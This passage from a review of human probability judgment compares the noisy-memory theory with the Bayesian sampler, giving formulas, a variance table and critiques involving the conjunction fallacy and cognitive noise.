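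A second experiment, with 66 students, fit the theory less well. The same difference averaged −3.90, and another combination that should also have averaged zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pool the two and report an average of −0.01, but the theory predicts zero for each, and the two deviations cancel when pooled. If all the answers were independent, each deviation would be about three standard errors from zero. The evidence against the theory is weaker than that because each student gave nine answers for each combination, so the answers are not independent. The deviations are also small on a 100-point scale.

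Costello and Watts also used combinations with an unequal number of terms on the two sides, which their theory predicts will leave a remainder of d or 2d. The remainders did cluster around one value and twice that value, and they gave an estimate of d for each student. Students with a higher estimated d committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57). Some of this correlation is automatic, because rating "cloudy and cold" too high relative to "cloudy" both commits the fallacy and raises the student's estimated d.

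Critics have also challenged the theory's account of the conjunction fallacy. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that noise can produce the fallacy only for very likely or very unlikely events, whereas people also commit it for others. This limit seems too strict, because noise can reverse the order of any two close estimates, wherever they lie on the scale. A more serious difficulty is that the theory allows a fallacy rate of at most 50 percent if memories of single and combined events are equally noisy, but more than 80 percent of people committed the fallacy in some of Tversky and Kahneman's tests. Costello and Watts answer that confounding factors inflated those rates, and that experiments which removed them, for instance by asking people to bet, found rates between 10 and 50 percent.

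The two sides might not balance if people misread combined events more often than single events. If the misreading rate for combined events is higher by e, the difference averages 2e × [P(A) + P(B) − 1], which is zero only when P(A) and P(B) add up to 1.

The successful tests are stronger evidence about the form of the bias than about its cause. Any process would pass them if its average estimates were the same linear function of the true probabilities for every kind of event, and misreading is only one such process.

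### Correcting a small mental sample

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same straight line while assuming that memories are accurate. In their theory, people recall or imagine only a few examples and judge from those. Such a small sample can give extreme estimates. Someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut stall, a hit, would conclude from the raw proportion that she never misses.

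A sensible person corrects for this by combining the sample with a prior. Zhu and colleagues assume a symmetric beta distribution, which works like β extra examples of each outcome:

estimate = (hits + β) / (N + 2β)

where N is the number of mental samples. With β = 1 and one successful throw, the estimate is 2/3. This is the formula that gives the Bayesian benchmark for a coin with a uniform prior, except that the evidence consists of remembered or imagined cases. Someone who has watched a coin land a thousand times, but judges it from ten remembered flips, corrects her estimate as if she had seen only those ten.

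Since the hits average N × P, the average estimate is again (1 − 2d)P + d, now with

d = β / (N + 2β)

With ten samples and a Beta(1.25, 1.25) prior, d is 1.25/12.5, or 0.1. The average estimate is therefore 0.14 for an event with probability 0.05 and 0.86 for one with probability 0.95, the same as when a person misreads a tenth of her memories.

Average estimates do not determine how many samples people draw, because any N that is eight times β gives d = 0.1. Zhu and colleagues used the frequency of phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" in written and spoken English to estimate which probabilities people usually deal with, and found a β of 0.27. With that β, about two samples would produce the same bias.

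The theories differ on whether the bias is a fault. Costello and Watts hold that noisy memory distorts a sound method. Zhu and colleagues hold that the correction for small samples makes estimates more accurate on average, but leaves people with judgments that are inconsistent with one another, because they draw a new sample for each question. The theories also differ on the effect of extra effort. Doubling the samples from 10 to 20 lowers d from 0.1 to 0.056 if people correct for small samples, but reading twice as many memories with the same error rate leaves d at 0.1. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which larger rewards led people to choose the likelier option more consistently, as they would if they drew more samples, but those experiments tested choices, not estimates.

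### Using the scatter to tell the theories apart

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, compare the variability of a person's repeated judgments with their average. Several studies had found that judgments vary most near the middle of the scale and least near the ends. The later version of the misreading theory, in which people draw a sample of memories and misread some of them, predicts this pattern. The original version, in which people count every memory they have, does not, because its scatter is the same for every event. Nor does a theory in which people compute one fixed answer and the same amount of noise is added everywhere.

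If m is a person's average answer, the later version of the misreading theory implies

variance = m(1 − m) / N

In the Bayesian sampler, the person shrinks her estimate after she has counted, which also shrinks the scatter:

variance = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] / N

A straight line fitted to the variance against m(1 − m) should therefore have an intercept of zero if people misread their memories and a negative intercept if they correct a sample. The table shows both cases for 10 samples and d = 0.1.

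| True probability | Average answer in both theories | Standard deviation if people misread memories | Standard deviation if people correct a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.139 | 0.101 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.158 | 0.126 |

The difference is clearest for an event that never happens. Every mental sample then contains no occurrences of the event, so a person who corrects the sample estimates 0.10 each time, while the estimates of a person who misreads memories vary around 0.10. Researchers have to compare events across the probability scale, because judgments of a single event cannot distinguish the two processes. At a probability of 0.5, for example, the estimates of a person who misreads memories and samples 16 of them vary almost as much as those of a person who corrects a sample of 10.

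Earlier attempts to compare the theories used the full distribution of answers. With 10 samples and β = 1.25, only 11 answers are possible, from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.08. People also give other answers, so which theory fits best depends on what the researcher assumes about errors in reporting estimates. Zhu and colleagues used a method that avoids this problem, but the fits were ambiguous and implied implausibly large samples.

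Sundh and colleagues checked on simulated data that their regression recovers the right parameters before applying it to existing and new judgments. They conclude that people draw a small number of samples and adjust them with a prior, as in the Bayesian sampler. Ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain this result, because equal extra scatter at every probability would raise the regression line and make it look more as if people were misreading their samples.

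The regression shows that the shrinkage happens after counting, but not that a Bayesian correction causes it. A person who counts her sample correctly but dislikes extreme numbers, and so moves every answer a fifth of the way towards 0.5, would produce the same line. This is the old response-bias explanation of conservatism in a new setting. Changing the sample size can distinguish the Bayesian sampler from this explanation, because the Bayesian correction should weaken as the sample grows, while the effect of a fixed dislike of extremes should stay the same.

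### Does noise cancel when people look for changes?

The theories described so far all predict estimates that are too moderate, but people who track a changing probability are accurate on average. Costello and Watts explain this accuracy with a second effect of the same noise. Someone tracking a changing probability must also judge whether recent outcomes still fit her current estimate. In their theory, she imagines samples from a source with that probability and checks how often they match what she saw. If she miscounts the imagined samples, the source seems more moderate than it is.

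Suppose 80 percent of recent draws were green and d is 0.1. An estimate from memory averages 0.74. But the estimate that makes the draws look most typical is 0.875, because imagined samples from a source that is 87.5 percent green seem to be 80 percent green on average. Noise lowers the estimate when people count remembered draws and raises it when they check an estimate against imagined samples. In the simulation of Gallistel's task, the two effects cancelled and the typical estimate was unbiased, as it was for the subjects.

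If the same misreading rate applies to both steps, each person's estimates should be roughly unbiased, however noisy they are. The ring task contradicts this, because some people's estimates were consistently biased towards the middle of the scale and others' towards its ends. The theory could account for these biases with separate error rates, a high counting rate for people biased towards the middle and a high checking rate for those biased towards the ends. This would be a natural extension, since Costello and Watts use a single rate for mathematical convenience. But the accuracy of the average would then depend on the mix of people in the experiment and would no longer follow from the theory.

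### Cognitive noise as a general explanation

Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review a much broader version of the idea for economists. They start from the premise that limited mental resources force the brain to represent information imprecisely. People should then make coarser decisions than the problem calls for, give different answers to the same question, and feel uncertain about their answers, and these three signs should appear together. In their account, the brain handles its imprecision in a broadly Bayesian way, so many biases may be the best response to it. The brain also directs its limited resources to where they matter, so the size of a bias should depend on context and experience, including features of a problem that look irrelevant.

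The idea that random error can produce systematic bias connects several explanations that otherwise seem separate. People who treat weak and strong signals as more alike than they are may be correcting for a vague impression of strength, just as the Bayesian sampler corrects for a small sample. Noise can also cause uncorrected errors, as in the misreading theory or in an inexact running count.

With a symmetric prior like the one Zhu and colleagues use, however, the optimal correction can make average estimates too moderate but never too extreme. It therefore can't by itself explain the subjects with extreme estimates in the ring task, or the overreaction to long sequences that Prat-Carrabin and Woodford found.

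The theories also depend on assumptions about the noise. Costello and Watts assume that misreadings are independent of one another. According to *Noise in Cognition*, behavioural noise is not independent from one judgment to the next, and it is not normally distributed. Correlated errors average out more slowly, so a person whose ten memories tend to be wrong together will give estimates as scattered as those of someone who recalled fewer. An estimate of N from that scatter may therefore be a poor guide to how many examples she recalled.

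Another objection is that noise may be only part of the explanation. *Noise and Bias*, the abstract of a talk on economic errors, proposes that people sometimes calculate imprecisely and sometimes use a simpler rule of thumb, and reports support from two experiments, one on probability judgments. This mixture would fit the people who left their estimate unchanged after a signal, or reset it to exactly 50 percent after an irrelevant clue. Smooth random error spreads answers out instead of clustering them at these values, unless people also round their answers or decide at random whether to respond at all.
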